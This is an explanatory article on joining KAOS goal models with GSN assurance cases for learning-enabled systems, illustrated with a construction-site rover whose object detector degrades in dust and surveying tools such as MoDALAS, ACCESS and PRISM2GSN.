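# Linking system requirements to assurance cases, before and during operation, to assess the effect of uncertainty on learning-enabled systems

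## What are requirements, assurance cases and uncertainty in a learning-enabled system?

A learning-enabled system (LES) has at least one part that learned its behavior from data. That part is a learning-enabled component (LEC), such as the neural network that a car or mobile robot uses to find objects in its camera images. Engineers who build such a system for use near people write down what it must do (the requirements) and why they believe it will do so (the assurance case). Both practices developed around conventional software, where a programmer has decided each step and a reviewer can read it. No one can tell by reading a learned component how it will handle an input unlike any in its training data, and the system will eventually encounter such inputs in operation.

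One example of a learning-enabled system is an autonomous rover, about a metre long, that carries tools to workers on a construction site and photographs the building's progress. Its camera feeds an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each person or vehicle in the image and labels it. A path planner, which is conventional software, steers around whatever the detector reports. The rover's main system-level requirement is to move around the site without hitting people. The requirement is "system-level" because meeting it depends on the whole machine and its surroundings, including the detector, the planner, the brakes and the state of the ground. The developers trained the detector mostly on images from clear weather, but the site has dust, rain and lens flare from low sun.

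### Why the detector has no full specification

An engineer can write a rule for the planner, such as keeping a set distance from every reported object, and a reviewer can check the code against it. A matching rule for the detector would have to define a person in terms of pixel values, and nobody knows how to write that. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) describes the training examples as taking the place of the written specification. This specification is always incomplete because no one can collect an example of every possible input. For inputs between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an image between two training images should get an answer between theirs. Formal proofs of robustness cover only narrow classes of change, such as small bounded shifts in pixel values, and do not scale to large networks,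 so engineers rely on testing.

Testing has the same gap. Take recall, the share of the people present whom the detector reports, and let q be the share of people in the test set who appear behind dust. Then

overall recall = (1 − q) × (recall in clear air) + q × (recall in dust).

If the test set has no dust, q is zero and recall in dust does not affect the score, so the detector could miss every person behind dust and score just as well. A little dust in the test set barely helps. Suppose recall is 0.99 in clear air and zero in dust, and one person in 200 in the test set is behind dust. The score is still about 0.985. When passing trucks put a quarter of the people behind dust, the same detector finds about 74 percent of all the people.

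A detector can also score well for the wrong reason. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on the snow behind the bears. If everyone in the rover's training images wears an orange vest, the network may have learned to detect the vest instead of the person, and test images from the same collection would not reveal the problem.

The effect of a given condition on a detector is hard to predict. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared driving detectors with their own clear-weather performance using mAP50, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects, penalizes false reports and accepts a box if it overlaps the true one by at least half. Rain cut the score by 19 percent for Faster R-CNN, 24 percent for YOLO11m and 35 percent for DETR. Night was worse than rain. Fog cut the score of YOLOv8m, a close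 relative of YOLO11m, by only 0.15 percent. Yet in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), which tested a detector for small drones, the same kind of score fell from 0.956 to 0.048 in the heaviest simulated fog. According to that paper, a drone against a plain background has little contrast to begin with, and fog removes it. Training on foggy images raised the score in moderate fog from 0.229 to 0.829, so better data can recover much of the loss if developers anticipate fog. The rover's engineers can't use either fog result to estimate the effect of dust, so they have to test their own detector.

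### Requirements and the goal model

KAOS, short for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied", is a method for working out requirements. Van Lamsweerde, in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, defines a goal as a statement of an objective that the system should achieve, where "system" includes the software and its environment. A goal model is a graph that breaks high-level goals into finer ones. In an AND refinement, the subgoals together satisfy the parent goal, and in an OR refinement, each branch is an alternative way to satisfy it. Refinement stops when each lowest-level goal can be assigned to a single agent (a program, a device or a person).

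KAOS uses the word "requirement" narrowly, for a goal that falls to one agent in the software. A goal that falls to an agent in the environment is an expectation, and the software cannot enforce it. The rover's system-level requirement is thus a high-level goal in KAOS terms, and a fragment of its goal model could read:

- Goal: The rover moves around the site without hitting people.
- Requirement on the object detector: Report every person within braking range.
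- Requirement on the path planner: Keep the set distance from every reported person.
- Expectation of site workers: Do not step into the rover's path inside its braking range.

The last three lines are there to secure the top one. Van Lamsweerde writes this as a satisfaction argument,

R, E, D ⊢ G,

which means that the requirements R, the expectations E and the domain properties D together entail the goal G. Domain properties are facts about the environment, such as how well tires grip wet gravel. KAOS also has a symbol, the obstacle, for a condition that would defeat a goal.

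The learned component makes this formula hard to satisfy. The detector is required to report "every person", but the National Academies state that perception built with machine learning will never be perfect. If the engineers instead require it to report, say, 99 percent of people, the requirement becomes achievable but the entailment no longer holds, because a rover that misses one person in a hundred may hit that person. The engineers then need further goals to cover the misses, such as a lower speed when detection is poor.

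### Claims, evidence and the assurance case

The reference text for graphical assurance cases is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body. It defines an assurance case as a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system will operate as intended for a defined use in a defined environment. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. A claim is a statement that the argument is meant to establish. Evidence is the material that ultimately supports the claims, such as test results, proofs, analyses and expert reviews.

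Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) draws the argument as a graph. Its "goals" are claims and its "solutions" are references to items of evidence. A "strategy" explains the step from a claim to the claims below it, and further symbols hold context, justifications and assumptions. Part of the rover's case might read:

- Goal: The rover does not hit people while it moves around the site.
- Goal, in support of the one above: The detector reports people reliably enough for the planner to avoid them.
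- Solution: Detector test report, site images from April.
- Assumption: The April images represent the conditions in which the rover will work.

A full case would add claims about the planner and the brakes. SCSC notes that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The notation makes the reasoning explicit so that readers can challenge it, and a reader of this fragment would probably challenge the assumption first.

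KAOS and GSN use the word "goal" differently. In KAOS a goal is an objective the rover should achieve, while in GSN it is a claim that the engineers assert and the reader may doubt. The shared word may have a historical cause, since SCSC lists KAOS among the influences on early GSN, which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The KAOS goal fails if the rover hits somebody, but the GSN goal can lose its support without anyone being harmed. If the April test turns out to have used mislabeled images, the rover may still drive safely for years, but the engineers no longer have grounds to say that it will. Engineers can join the two models because the top lines of the two fragments concern the same behavior.

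### Kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or in its measurement, while epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. For learned components, the National Academies attribute epistemic uncertainty to insufficient data and offer a rough check. If accuracy is still rising as engineers add training examples, more data will reduce the error. Sources of aleatoric uncertainty include sensor noise, labeling mistakes and things the sensor cannot observe. Better equipment removes some of this uncertainty but not all of it, since a camera cannot detect objects hidden around a corner.

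A dust cloud can cause both epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. Suppose thin dust leaves a worker faintly visible, and the rover's detector misses her because its training images had no dust in them. That error is epistemic, and training on a few thousand dusty images may fix it. If the cloud hides her completely, more training won't help the detector see her, and where the cloud drifts in the next second is, for the rover, a matter of chance. The rover then needs to respond differently, such as by slowing down or using another sensor. The National Academies recommend this kind of hedging whenever a system cannot tell what is ahead of it.

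The meanings of "aleatoric" and "epistemic" vary somewhat between fields. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots, uses "aleatoric" for random noise and gaps in the data, and "epistemic" for risks discovered only while the robot is working.

Engineers also sort conditions by whether anyone thought of them beforehand. A known unknown is a condition that people can describe in advance without knowing its effect. Dust, rain and lens flare are known unknowns for the rover. Its engineers can even simulate them, but they have to measure how a particular dust cloud affects detection. An unknown unknown is a condition that nobody identified before it occurred. For example, the site might install new floodlights whose flicker lays dark bands across the camera image, when no one on the project had ever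 considered flicker. Once the engineers identify the flicker, it becomes a known unknown. The National Academies expect such surprises wherever a system works in an open world, even under the conditions its designers planned for.

### Hazards, violations and accidents

A safety analysis has to distinguish between hazards, mishaps and risk. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapts its terms from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety. A hazard is a real or potential condition that can lead to harm. A mishap, the standard's word for an accident, is an event or series of events that results in harm. Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. A requirement violation is distinct from all three, and occurs when the system or one of its components fails to do what was specified.

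On the rover, dust between the camera and a worker is a hazard. If the detector then fails to report the worker within braking range, it violates its requirement. If the rover hits the worker, that is an accident. Each of these can occur without the next. The dust may be thin enough that the detector still reports everyone, and a worker it misses may be walking away. An accident can also happen while the detector and the planner meet their requirements, as when someone steps out from behind a stack of pipes a metre ahead of the rover. In that case, the expectation about site workers failed. Accident counts are therefore a poor early warning, since a rover can violate the detector's requirement every dusty afternoon for months before anyone gets hurt.

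### When operation breaks the assumptions

Engineers gather most of their evidence at design time, before deployment, and rely on it at run time, when the system is operating. Suppose the rover's April tests took place on damp ground, and by July every passing truck raises dust. The rover has not changed, and the test report is still accurate about the images it covers, but the assumption that those images represent the working conditions is now false. The claim about the detector loses its support, and so does the higher-level claim about people that depends on it. In GSN, a claim holds only in a context where its assumptions are true. Kapusta and colleagues limit their top-level claim in the same way with the words "while operating within its defined scope". They also make any declaration of assurance depend on continued work to maintain it after deployment.

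For autonomous vehicles and robots, part of that scope is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the designers intend the system to operate. The rover's ODD might be daylight, firm ground and no more than light dust. Writing this down is useful, but the rover must then use the same dusty camera to detect when the dust is no longer light. The National Academies warn that a detector of ODD limits makes errors of its own if it relies on machine learning. Performance also drops in parts of the ODD where training data are sparse. Designers cannot check some assumptions before deployment, including that the training data vary in every way that will matter.

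Some of the checking therefore has to happen while the system runs. Abeywickrama and colleagues distinguish static assurance, which rests on evidence from development, from dynamic assurance, which checks whether the system still meets its safety requirements in operation. Their example is a wheeled robot that patrols a nuclear store. Its controller compares each radiation reading with two thresholds, slowing the robot above the lower one and stopping it above the higher one. The construction rover has a harder problem because it has no instrument that measures how many people its detector is missing, whereas a dose meter measures radiation directly.

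Many systems that adjust themselves in operation use a MAPE-K loop, which stands for monitor, analyze, plan and execute over shared knowledge. On the rover, the monitor step collects values such as speed, the distance to nearby objects and an estimate of the detector's reliability. The analyze step compares these values with the requirements and determines whether anything has to change. If dust has degraded detection, the plan step selects a response, such as lowering the top speed and keeping farther from objects, and works out the settings for this particular machine. The execute step applies them when it is safe to make the change, for example not in the middle of a fast turn. All the steps use the knowledge store, which holds current readings, the goal model and the list of available responses. When the dust clears, a later pass through the loop restores the old settings. Engineers write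 the goal model and the responses at design time, so the loop can act only on conditions they gave it a way to measure.

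## How can a requirements model and an assurance case be joined?

The rover's goal model and its assurance case both start from the statement that the rover moves around the site without hitting people, but they break it down differently. The goal model divides the work among the detector, the planner and the brakes, while the assurance case divides the statement into smaller claims that a reader can check against test reports and analyses. An engineer who learns that dust has degraded the detector needs more than the shared statement to find out which requirement is at risk and which claims have lost their support.

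### Comparing the models element by element

Most elements of a KAOS goal model have a rough counterpart in GSN.

| Goal model (KAOS) | Assurance case (GSN) | On the rover | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Claim | The rover does not hit people | A goal is something to achieve, and it stays in the model on days when the rover fails it. Engineers have to withdraw or repair a claim that proves false. |
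| Refinement into subgoals | Argument strategy and subclaims | The detector reports people and the planner avoids them | A refinement divides a task. A strategy has to explain why the subclaims are enough. |
| Obstacle | Defeater | Dust hides a worker; the April test had no dusty images | An obstacle is a condition in the world. A defeater is a reason for doubt, and may exist when nothing is wrong with the rover. |
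| Domain property or expectation | Context or assumption | Workers stay out of the rover's path | The goal model uses it as a premise. A reader of the assurance case may ask why anyone should accept it. |
| Agent responsible for a requirement | No direct counterpart | The object detector | A claim need not name the component that makes it true. |
| No direct counterpart | Solution (evidence) | The April test report | A goal model has no place for test results. |

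A KAOS goal becomes a claim only when someone asserts that a particular rover, running a particular version of its detector, achieves it. The claim needs evidence, which a goal model does not contain.

The difference between satisfying a requirement and having evidence that it is satisfied matters most at the bottom of the two trees. In the goal model, the subgoals together entail the parent, but that gives no reason to believe that the detector does report every person. The detector might meet its requirement all summer without anyone keeping a record, or violate it in July even though the April report was excellent evidence for it. If engineers copied the goal tree into GSN box by box, every bottom claim in the resulting argument would lack support. Such claims are marked "undeveloped" in GSN.

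Engineers also respond differently to obstacles and defeaters. To deal with the obstacle of dust, they might add a resolution goal that makes the rover slow down when detection is poor. The assurance case then needs several new claims, including that the rover can recognize when detection is poor and that the lower speed leaves enough time to stop. Mislabeled test images are a defeater with no corresponding obstacle. The engineers have to relabel the images and repeat the test, but they don't have to change the goal model.

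### Using the evaluated goal model as evidence

MoDALAS (Model-Driven Assurance for Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems) is a research framework whose developers demonstrated it on a laboratory rover with a camera-based detector. It keeps the KAOS model and the GSN case separate and connects them at one point. Its example case has three claims:

- C1: The rover navigates its environment safely.
- C2, under a strategy of offline validation, covers the work done before deployment. Its solutions, Sn1 to Sn3, are formal proofs, test results and simulations.
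- C3, under a strategy of run-time analysis: The system's requirements remain satisfied as conditions change. Its solution, Sn4, is the evaluation of the KAOS goal model while the rover operates.

In this arrangement, the goal model is not evidence by itself, but an engineer can show a reviewer a record that the rover compared its goals with measured values and that the goals held. Unlike Sn1 to Sn3, this record does not exist when the reviewer first reads the case, so the reviewer can judge only the procedure that will produce it.

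Sn4 is stronger evidence for some goals than for others. The rover can measure its distance to a reported object fairly directly, but it has no such measurement for people the detector missed. For those, MoDALAS relies on a behavior oracle, a second neural network that predicts from the same image how well the detector will perform. The example case contains no claim about the oracle's accuracy. A full case would need one, because an oracle that fails to recognize a dust cloud will produce a record of satisfied goals even if the detector is missing people.

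A single connection is also too coarse. If the dust is thick enough to make the evaluation fail, C3 loses its support, and so does C1. The same dust is a reason to doubt that the offline test results under C2 apply to the conditions on site, but the case has no link to show this. An engineer also cannot trace a particular obstacle in the goal model to a particular claim, because the whole model enters the argument as one piece of evidence. This hardly matters in a case with three claims, but in a case with hundreds, the engineer would have to search for the affected claims by hand.

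### Generating the argument from the design

Engineers can get finer connections by deriving the argument from the system's design. *Model-Based Design for CPS with Learning-Enabled Components* (Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2019) describes Vanderbilt University's ALC toolchain as a single environment for the architecture model, the training data, the trained networks, the test results and the GSN safety case. ALC stands for "Assurance-based Learning-enabled CPS", and CPS are cyber-physical systems, machines that software controls. A GSN node can refer to a block in the architecture model, and a solution can link to the data behind it. On the rover, the claim about the detector would point to the detector block, and the solution would point to the stored April results. Because the toolchain also keeps each trained network and its data, a reviewer could tell which version of the detector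 produced the results. This record matters more for the detector than for the planner, because retraining changes the detector's behavior without changing its name or its place in the architecture.

Someone still has to write the argument. Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation*, propose a tool that would build most of it, with the ALC toolchain as its planned platform. The tool starts from a top claim, a model of which components depend on which, and an evidence store. The store is a table that lists a claim about each component, the type of evidence for it and the assumptions under which it holds. The tool then repeats three operations:

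- Seal: Search the store for evidence that supports a claim directly, and close the branch if there is enough.
- Expand: If there is none, break the claim into claims about the components it depends on.
- Link: Keep finished branches, so that the same claim elsewhere in the tree can reuse them.

If a claim lacks sufficient evidence, the tool labels it "orphaned" and stops, because nobody can argue the safety claim without new evidence.

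The worked example is a remote-control car that must keep a minimum distance from the car ahead. Seal finds no evidence for the top claim, so Expand splits it into claims about measuring the distance, detecting the other car and applying the brakes. The distance claim leads to the lidar, a laser range sensor; the detection claim leads to the camera; and the braking claim leads to wheel slip, wheel speed, distance and position. By the sixth iteration, every branch ends in evidence.

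The detection branch shows how an assurance case can leave out evidence about a learned component. The evidence store lists software testing for the neural network that recognizes the vehicle ahead, on the assumption that the network's weights are correct. Yet the run that Ramakrishna and colleagues describe treats the detection claim as having no direct evidence. It expands the claim to the camera, finds tests showing that the camera captures images in adequate light, and closes the branch. Those tests do not show that the network recognizes a car. On the rover, the same steps would let a camera test support the claim that the detector reports people, and the argument would contain no evidence about the detector itself, the component that needs it most. The design model correctly shows that the detector needs the camera to run, but that dependency gives no reason to believe the detector's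 output.

The logical connectives also need care. The tool joins claims with AND and OR, as a goal model does, and passes a confidence score up the tree, taking the lowest score at an AND and the highest at an OR. In the example, an OR joins the situation where the car ahead is stationary with the situation where it is moving. Ramakrishna and colleagues state that the argument needs sufficient evidence for both, but taking the highest score could let strong evidence for the stationary car hide weak evidence for the moving one. In a goal model, OR lets engineers choose between designs, but here the car could meet either situation.

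A person still has to translate the certification requirement into the top claim, attach each piece of evidence to a component, state the assumptions and decide when the evidence is sufficient. The translation needs a second reader. In the paper, the text requires the distance to stay above the minimum, but the printed formula reverses the inequality. This is probably only a slip, but Link, Seal and Expand would not catch it, because they work from dependencies between components and would build the same tree beneath either version.

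Ramakrishna and colleagues also cite a warning by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson that safety cases invite confirmation bias, and that developers should instead try to show how a system could become unsafe. Their example is from the Nimrod Review, an independent inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. The aircraft's safety case assumed that a history of safe operation made the aircraft safe, and it brought no real improvement in safety. The Seal operation has the same weakness, because it searches only for evidence that supports a claim. A goal model could help here, because its obstacles already list ways the system could fail. An engineer could require each branch to stay open until it addresses every obstacle attached to the matching goal.

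### Linking claims to artifacts so that changes show

Both models will change many times before the rover reaches a site, for example when developers retrain the detector, a supplier discontinues a sensor, or somebody rewrites part of the planner. Change-impact analysis identifies which claims a change affects. It is mostly manual, and according to a survey that Abeywickrama and colleagues cite, it tends to be too pessimistic, so engineers re-examine claims that the change did not affect.

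One problem is that GSN developed when documents were on paper, so a solution refers to a test report by name and a person has to find it. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) replaces the name with a link that a program can follow. ACCESS, short for "Assurance Case Centric Engineering of Safety-critical Systems", is a development method with seven steps, the last two of which concern run time. Its software tool is ACME. In ACME, an "artifact" element records a file's type, its location and a rule to run on its contents, and a solution or context in the GSN diagram cites that element. When an engineer asks for an evaluation, ACME follows the citations and runs the rules in a way that depends on the file type. It queries spreadsheets and design models, and it sends mathematical proofs to Isabelle, a program that checks them. ACME then shows an error marker wherever a check has failed.

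The method's main case study is an autonomous underwater vehicle. One rule checks the power supply of its proximity sensor, using a spreadsheet that gives each part's failure rate in failures per billion hours. The rule computes the single-point failure metric,

SPFM = 1 − (rate of dangerous failures that no safety mechanism catches) / (total failure rate of safety-related parts),

and passes if the result is above 0.9. For the parts that Wei and colleagues list, the uncaught failures add up to 8.5 and the total is 129, so the metric is about 0.934. Suppose a buyer replaces the inductor, which has a failure rate of 15, with a cheaper one rated at 40 that fails in the same ways. The metric drops to about 0.896. The next evaluation would then flag the evidence that depends on the spreadsheet, even if the buyer had never heard of the safety case.

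Another part of the case concerns the vehicle's Last Response Engine, a safety controller between the operator and the autopilot. The claim is that whenever the controller senses a close static obstacle, it advises the autopilot to enter a high-caution mode and reduce speed to 0.1 metres per second. Three solutions support this claim, each linked to a formal model of the controller. ACME checks that the model contains the right transitions into the high-caution mode and that entering it sets the speed. Isabelle checks a proof that the controller cannot get stuck. When Wei and colleagues introduced an error to test the mechanism, ACME marked the solution that cites the proof.

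All three links end at a model. The claim that the vehicle's software behaves like the model is still undeveloped, and the vehicle had not reached operational trials. The rules can also be too strict or too loose. The rule for the transitions finds them by name, so renaming one could raise a flag when nothing about safety has changed. A rule that is too loose is worse, because it can miss a real problem. On the rover, a rule might check that the April report covers the installed version of the detector and shows a recall of at least 0.95. Retraining the detector would correctly trigger this rule, but a new report that met both conditions would pass even if it included no dusty images, because no rule covers dust. An engineer could prevent this by going through the obstacles in the goal model and writing at least one rule for each.

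Another limit is that ACCESS finds a broken claim only when an engineer runs the evaluation. Wei and colleagues leave automatic notification and version control for the case and its artifacts to future work. Some changes also don't appear in the developers' files. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many AI applications depend on models that outside companies maintain and may update without notice. If the rover's detector ran on such a service, its behavior could change without any change to the linked files.

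To see whether the method saves time, Wei and colleagues asked three engineers of similar experience to apply it to the same two subsystems. On a power supply unit, the engineer who used text documents needed 505 minutes, excluding the two run-time steps, which text documents could not support. The engineer who used general modeling tools needed 262 minutes for all the steps, and the one who used ACME needed 87. Without the run-time steps, they needed 185 and 83 minutes. Most of the saving came from checking artifacts and evaluating the case, where ACME reduced 380 minutes of manual work to four. However, with only one engineer per method, the results may partly reflect differences between the engineers, and Wei and colleagues did not measure whether the three assurance cases were equally good.

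### Feeding verification results into the case

Model checkers are programs that examine every behavior a model allows, and software can turn their results into an argument with little interpretation. The continuous-assurance framework that Abeywickrama and colleagues proposed in 2025 builds on this. Its three phases cover design time, run time and "evolution time", when engineers modify a system already in use. The paper implements only the design-time phase, for the robot that patrols a nuclear store.

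Two kinds of model checking supply the evidence. RoboChart, a graphical language for describing robot controllers, works with FDR4, which checks yes-or-no properties, such as whether the robot's safety controller can ever get stuck. PRISM calculates probabilities and expected values, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone. Engineers supply the probabilities that go into PRISM. For the rover, they would have to supply the chance that the detector misses a person in dust, which they do not know. They could use PRISM to see how much the result depends on that number.

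PRISM2GSN is an add-on for the Eclipse programming environment. When an engineer saves the file of properties for PRISM to check, the add-on runs PRISM and rewrites the GSN argument, with one subclaim for each property. Each subclaim has the formula as its context and PRISM's result as its solution. The engineer does not have to ask for an evaluation, as in ACCESS. The automation covers fewer steps, however. Engineers manually link the RoboChart results and insert the tags that later phases will use to identify which claims depend on monitoring. The description of the trigger suggests that editing the robot model without saving the property file would leave the old argument in place.

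Automation also cannot tell whether a formula means what its author intended. One of the PRISM properties has the description that warning-level radiation always triggers the robot's Caution mode. The formula is

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)],

where F means "eventually", rad = 1 is radiation at the warning level and sw = 1 is Caution mode. It requires only that, with probability 1, the robot is at some point in Caution mode while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that ignored nine warnings and slowed down at the tenth would satisfy it. PRISM can therefore be right about the formula while the English claim is false, and regenerating the argument will repeat the error every time. Someone has to read the sentence and the formula side by side.

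### Having a language model write the case

A full safety case can run to more than 500 pages, so having a language model draft it is appealing. Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation*, tested this with GPT-4 through the ChatGPT website. They first used 19 questions to test it on the rules of GSN and on producing small fragments. Then they had it generate 32 safety cases for two systems, an X-ray system and a machine-learned component that recognizes tire noise in a vehicle. Across four experiments, they varied how much the prompt explained about the application and about GSN.

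For each system they had an existing safety case as a reference. They rated the generated cases on structural correctness, how closely their meaning matched the reference, and whether the argument was reasonable. They found the arguments moderately accurate and reasonable, and close in meaning to the references. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and newer ones would probably do better on all three measures.

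A high score would not show whether a case is sound, because these measures only compare one text with another. A generated case for the rover could match an expert's case line by line and cite a "detector test report, dusty site images" when nobody has run that test. Sivakumar and colleagues also warn about invented content. Typed links offer some protection, since a made-up report has no file to link to, but they do not protect against a poor argument from a real report.

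According to the same paper, GPT-4 may answer the same prompt differently each time. This is a serious drawback for change-impact analysis. When PRISM2GSN produces an argument that differs from the last one, a property or a result has changed. But two drafts from a language model can differ even when nothing about the rover has changed, so an engineer comparing them could not tell which differences matter. It would be safer to generate a draft once and then maintain it with links and rules.

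Language models may be more useful for finding defeaters. Sivakumar and colleagues mention a proposal by Viger and others to have GPT-4 suggest doubts about an existing argument, which had not been tested empirically as of 2023. Errors are much less harmful in this role, because a reviewer can dismiss a bad objection in a few minutes, while an unsupported claim in a long safety case may go unnoticed for years.

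More recent proposals constrain how assurance cases are drafted and separate drafting from checking. Lee and colleagues provide templates for fitting claims, arguments and evidence together. They also sketch a process in which a "builder" sets up the case from risk assessments and updates it after each round of testing, while a government body or accredited third party uses a "validator" to check that the case is complete and its evidence authentic. The validator would check whether the report on dusty images exists, regardless of whether an engineer or a language model had written the claim.

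## How are hazardous conditions tied to requirements at design time?

Engineers can check an assurance case against a hazardous condition, such as dust, only if the goal model already includes that condition. In KAOS, they add such conditions through obstacle analysis. They identify obstacles to each goal, assess how likely and how serious each one is, and resolve the ones that matter. They then look for obstacles to the goals they have just added. Van Lamsweerde and Letier observe in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* that first drafts of goals tend to be too ideal. "The detector reports every person within braking range" is a goal of this kind.

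### When a condition counts as an obstacle

Let G be a goal, O a candidate obstacle and Dom the known properties of the domain. O is an obstacle to G if

{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G (obstruction), and

{O, Dom} ⊭ false (consistency).

The first condition means that O, together with the domain knowledge Dom, implies that the goal fails. The second means that O does not contradict Dom, so it could happen. Suppose O is "a dust cloud completely hides a worker within braking range", and Dom states that the detector cannot report someone who does not appear in the image. Then the goal fails, and nothing in Dom rules out such a cloud.

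The second condition rules out obstacles that can't occur. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's example is a device that must raise an alarm whenever it is running and its pressure is too low. An engineer might propose the obstacle that the alarm stays silent while the device is both running and starting up. That would violate the goal, but the device can't be in both modes at once.

If thin dust lowers the detector's recall from 0.99 to 0.92, the detector may still report the one worker in range, so thin dust does not imply that the goal fails. Engineers can avoid this problem by stating the goal as a rate, for example that the detector reports at least 95 percent of the people in range, which a recall of 0.92 violates by definition.

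### Finding obstacles

Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend starting with goals that belong to a single agent, because their obstacles are more specific. The formal technique is to negate the goal and work backwards through the domain properties. One of their examples, based on a real incident, is an aircraft that should have reverse thrust available whenever it is moving on the runway. Its engineers assume the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway, and require the software to enable reverse thrust whenever the wheels turn. The negated assumption is that the aircraft is moving on the runway but its wheels are not turning. The wheels turn only if they are out, not blocked and not aquaplaning, so there are at least three obstacles. In each case, the software can meet its requirement while the pilot has no reverse thrust.

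This technique needs goals and domain properties written in temporal logic. A cheaper alternative is a set of rules of thumb, which van Lamsweerde and Letier describe as less accurate and not guaranteed to be complete. One rule concerns agents that depend on information about an object. The information may be unavailable, late or wrong, and wrong information may be outdated or confused with something else. The rover's planner depends on the detector in this way:

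- Unavailable: Dust hides a worker.
- Late: The detector reports her after the rover has passed the last point at which it could brake.
- Confused: The detector labels her as a post.
- Outdated: She has moved since the camera took the image.

An engineer who was thinking only about dust might have stopped at the first.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier tried their techniques on London's ambulance dispatching system, which failed twice in October and November 1992. They reconstructed the system's goal model from the inquiry report and derived obstacles from the model. The obstacles covered the problems that had occurred and many that had not. One obstacle, an ambulance crew taking a mobilization order meant for another ambulance, caused many of the reported failures because the system's designers had handled it badly. The inquiry report also described the failures, so the exercise provides little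 evidence of how many of these obstacles an engineer would have found in advance.

### Judging which obstacles matter

Van Lamsweerde and Letier do not cover risk assessment in their paper. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde assess risk using probabilistic goals in *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*. Many goals have the form "if C, then T", and the probability that such a goal is satisfied is the share of behaviors with C that also have T. Experts estimate the probabilities of the lowest-level obstacles, and engineers use these estimates to calculate probabilities up the obstacle tree and then up the goal tree. The severity of an obstacle's consequences depends on the gap between the goal's calculated probability and the minimum set in the requirements or regulations.

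Suppose the rover's detector has to report a person in 99.9 percent of encounters within braking range. Thick dust hides the person in 2 percent of encounters, and lens flare does so in 0.3 percent. If the detector otherwise reports everyone, dust alone reduces the probability of satisfaction to 0.98 and flare alone reduces it to 0.997. The shortfalls are 0.019 and 0.002, so the engineers should deal with dust first. They can use a site log to estimate how often trucks raise dust, but they have to measure how dust affects the detector.

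### Resolving an obstacle

One way to resolve an obstacle is to prevent it by adding a goal that it never occurs. For example, the site crew could water the haul road so that trucks raise no dust. In KAOS, watering the road would be an expectation of the crew.

Engineers can also reassign the goal to another agent. A lidar could take over detecting people, or a remote operator could drive the rover while trucks are moving. The new agent needs its own obstacle analysis, since dust also scatters laser light and operators get distracted.

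A third option is to weaken the goal, for example to "report every *visible* person within braking range". Dust then no longer violates the goal, but the hidden worker is no safer. Van Lamsweerde and Letier therefore have engineers carry the change through the rest of the goal tree by making a neighboring goal stricter or a higher goal weaker. On the rover, either the planner gets a new requirement to avoid places where dust may hide people, or the top-level goal is weakened to not hitting visible people, which would be hard to defend to the people working on the site.

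Mitigation protects a higher-level goal when a goal beneath it fails. In van Lamsweerde and Letier's example, water flows into a mine faster than planned, so the goal of limiting the flow fails, but an alarm and an evacuation keep the miners from drowning. *MoDALAS* (Langford, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives its rover two such resolution goals. G17 is to slow down and keep more distance from objects, and G16 is to carry out a fail-safe procedure such as halting. The detector may still miss people while either goal is in force, but the rover should not hit them.

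Milder responses include making an obstacle rarer, perhaps by rewarding truck drivers who keep to the speed limit, and having the system restore the goal soon after the obstacle occurs, as when a jet of air clears the lens. If the consequences are minor, engineers may do nothing. Van Lamsweerde and Letier advise against choosing a response too early, because an obstacle that looks minor may later turn out to threaten other goals.

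In Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's method, a proposed countermeasure must pass two tests. The obstacle must not defeat the countermeasure, and the countermeasure, together with the other goals, must secure some goal higher in the tree. G17 only partly passes the first test. The rover can slow down in dust whether or not it detects anyone, but it can keep more distance only from people it detects, which excludes those hidden by dust. The lower speed therefore has to provide most of the protection.

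Cailliau and van Lamsweerde also show that a countermeasure that passes both tests makes the higher goal more likely to hold. If the obstacle would otherwise always defeat that goal, and nothing changes when the obstacle is absent, the gain is

P(O) × P(higher goal holds, given O and the countermeasure).

If thick dust occurs in 2 percent of encounters and halting avoids a collision in 90 percent of those, the gain is 0.018. This overstates the benefit somewhat, because some hidden workers would have been walking away from the rover anyway.

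Dust, rain and lens flare can occur together, and writing every combination into the goals would soon make the model unreadable. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde instead attach each exception and its countermeasure to the affected goal and leave the normal goals unchanged. This also lets engineers match each obstacle to the monitor that will detect it at run time.

### What hazard methods add

Obstacle analysis starts from a goal and looks for ways in which it could fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed, starts from the losses that people want to avoid. For the rover, one loss is an injured worker. The hazard behind it is the rover moving toward a person who is closer than its stopping distance. The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what and on the basis of which feedback, and checks each command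 for four ways of being unsafe. On the rover, the command to brake could be:

- missing, when a worker is in the rover's path;
- given when it creates a hazard, such as in front of a reversing truck;
- given too late;
- ended too soon, while the worker is still in the way.

Finally, the analyst looks for scenarios that would lead to each unsafe command. For example, the planner might fail to brake because dust kept the detector from reporting a worker.

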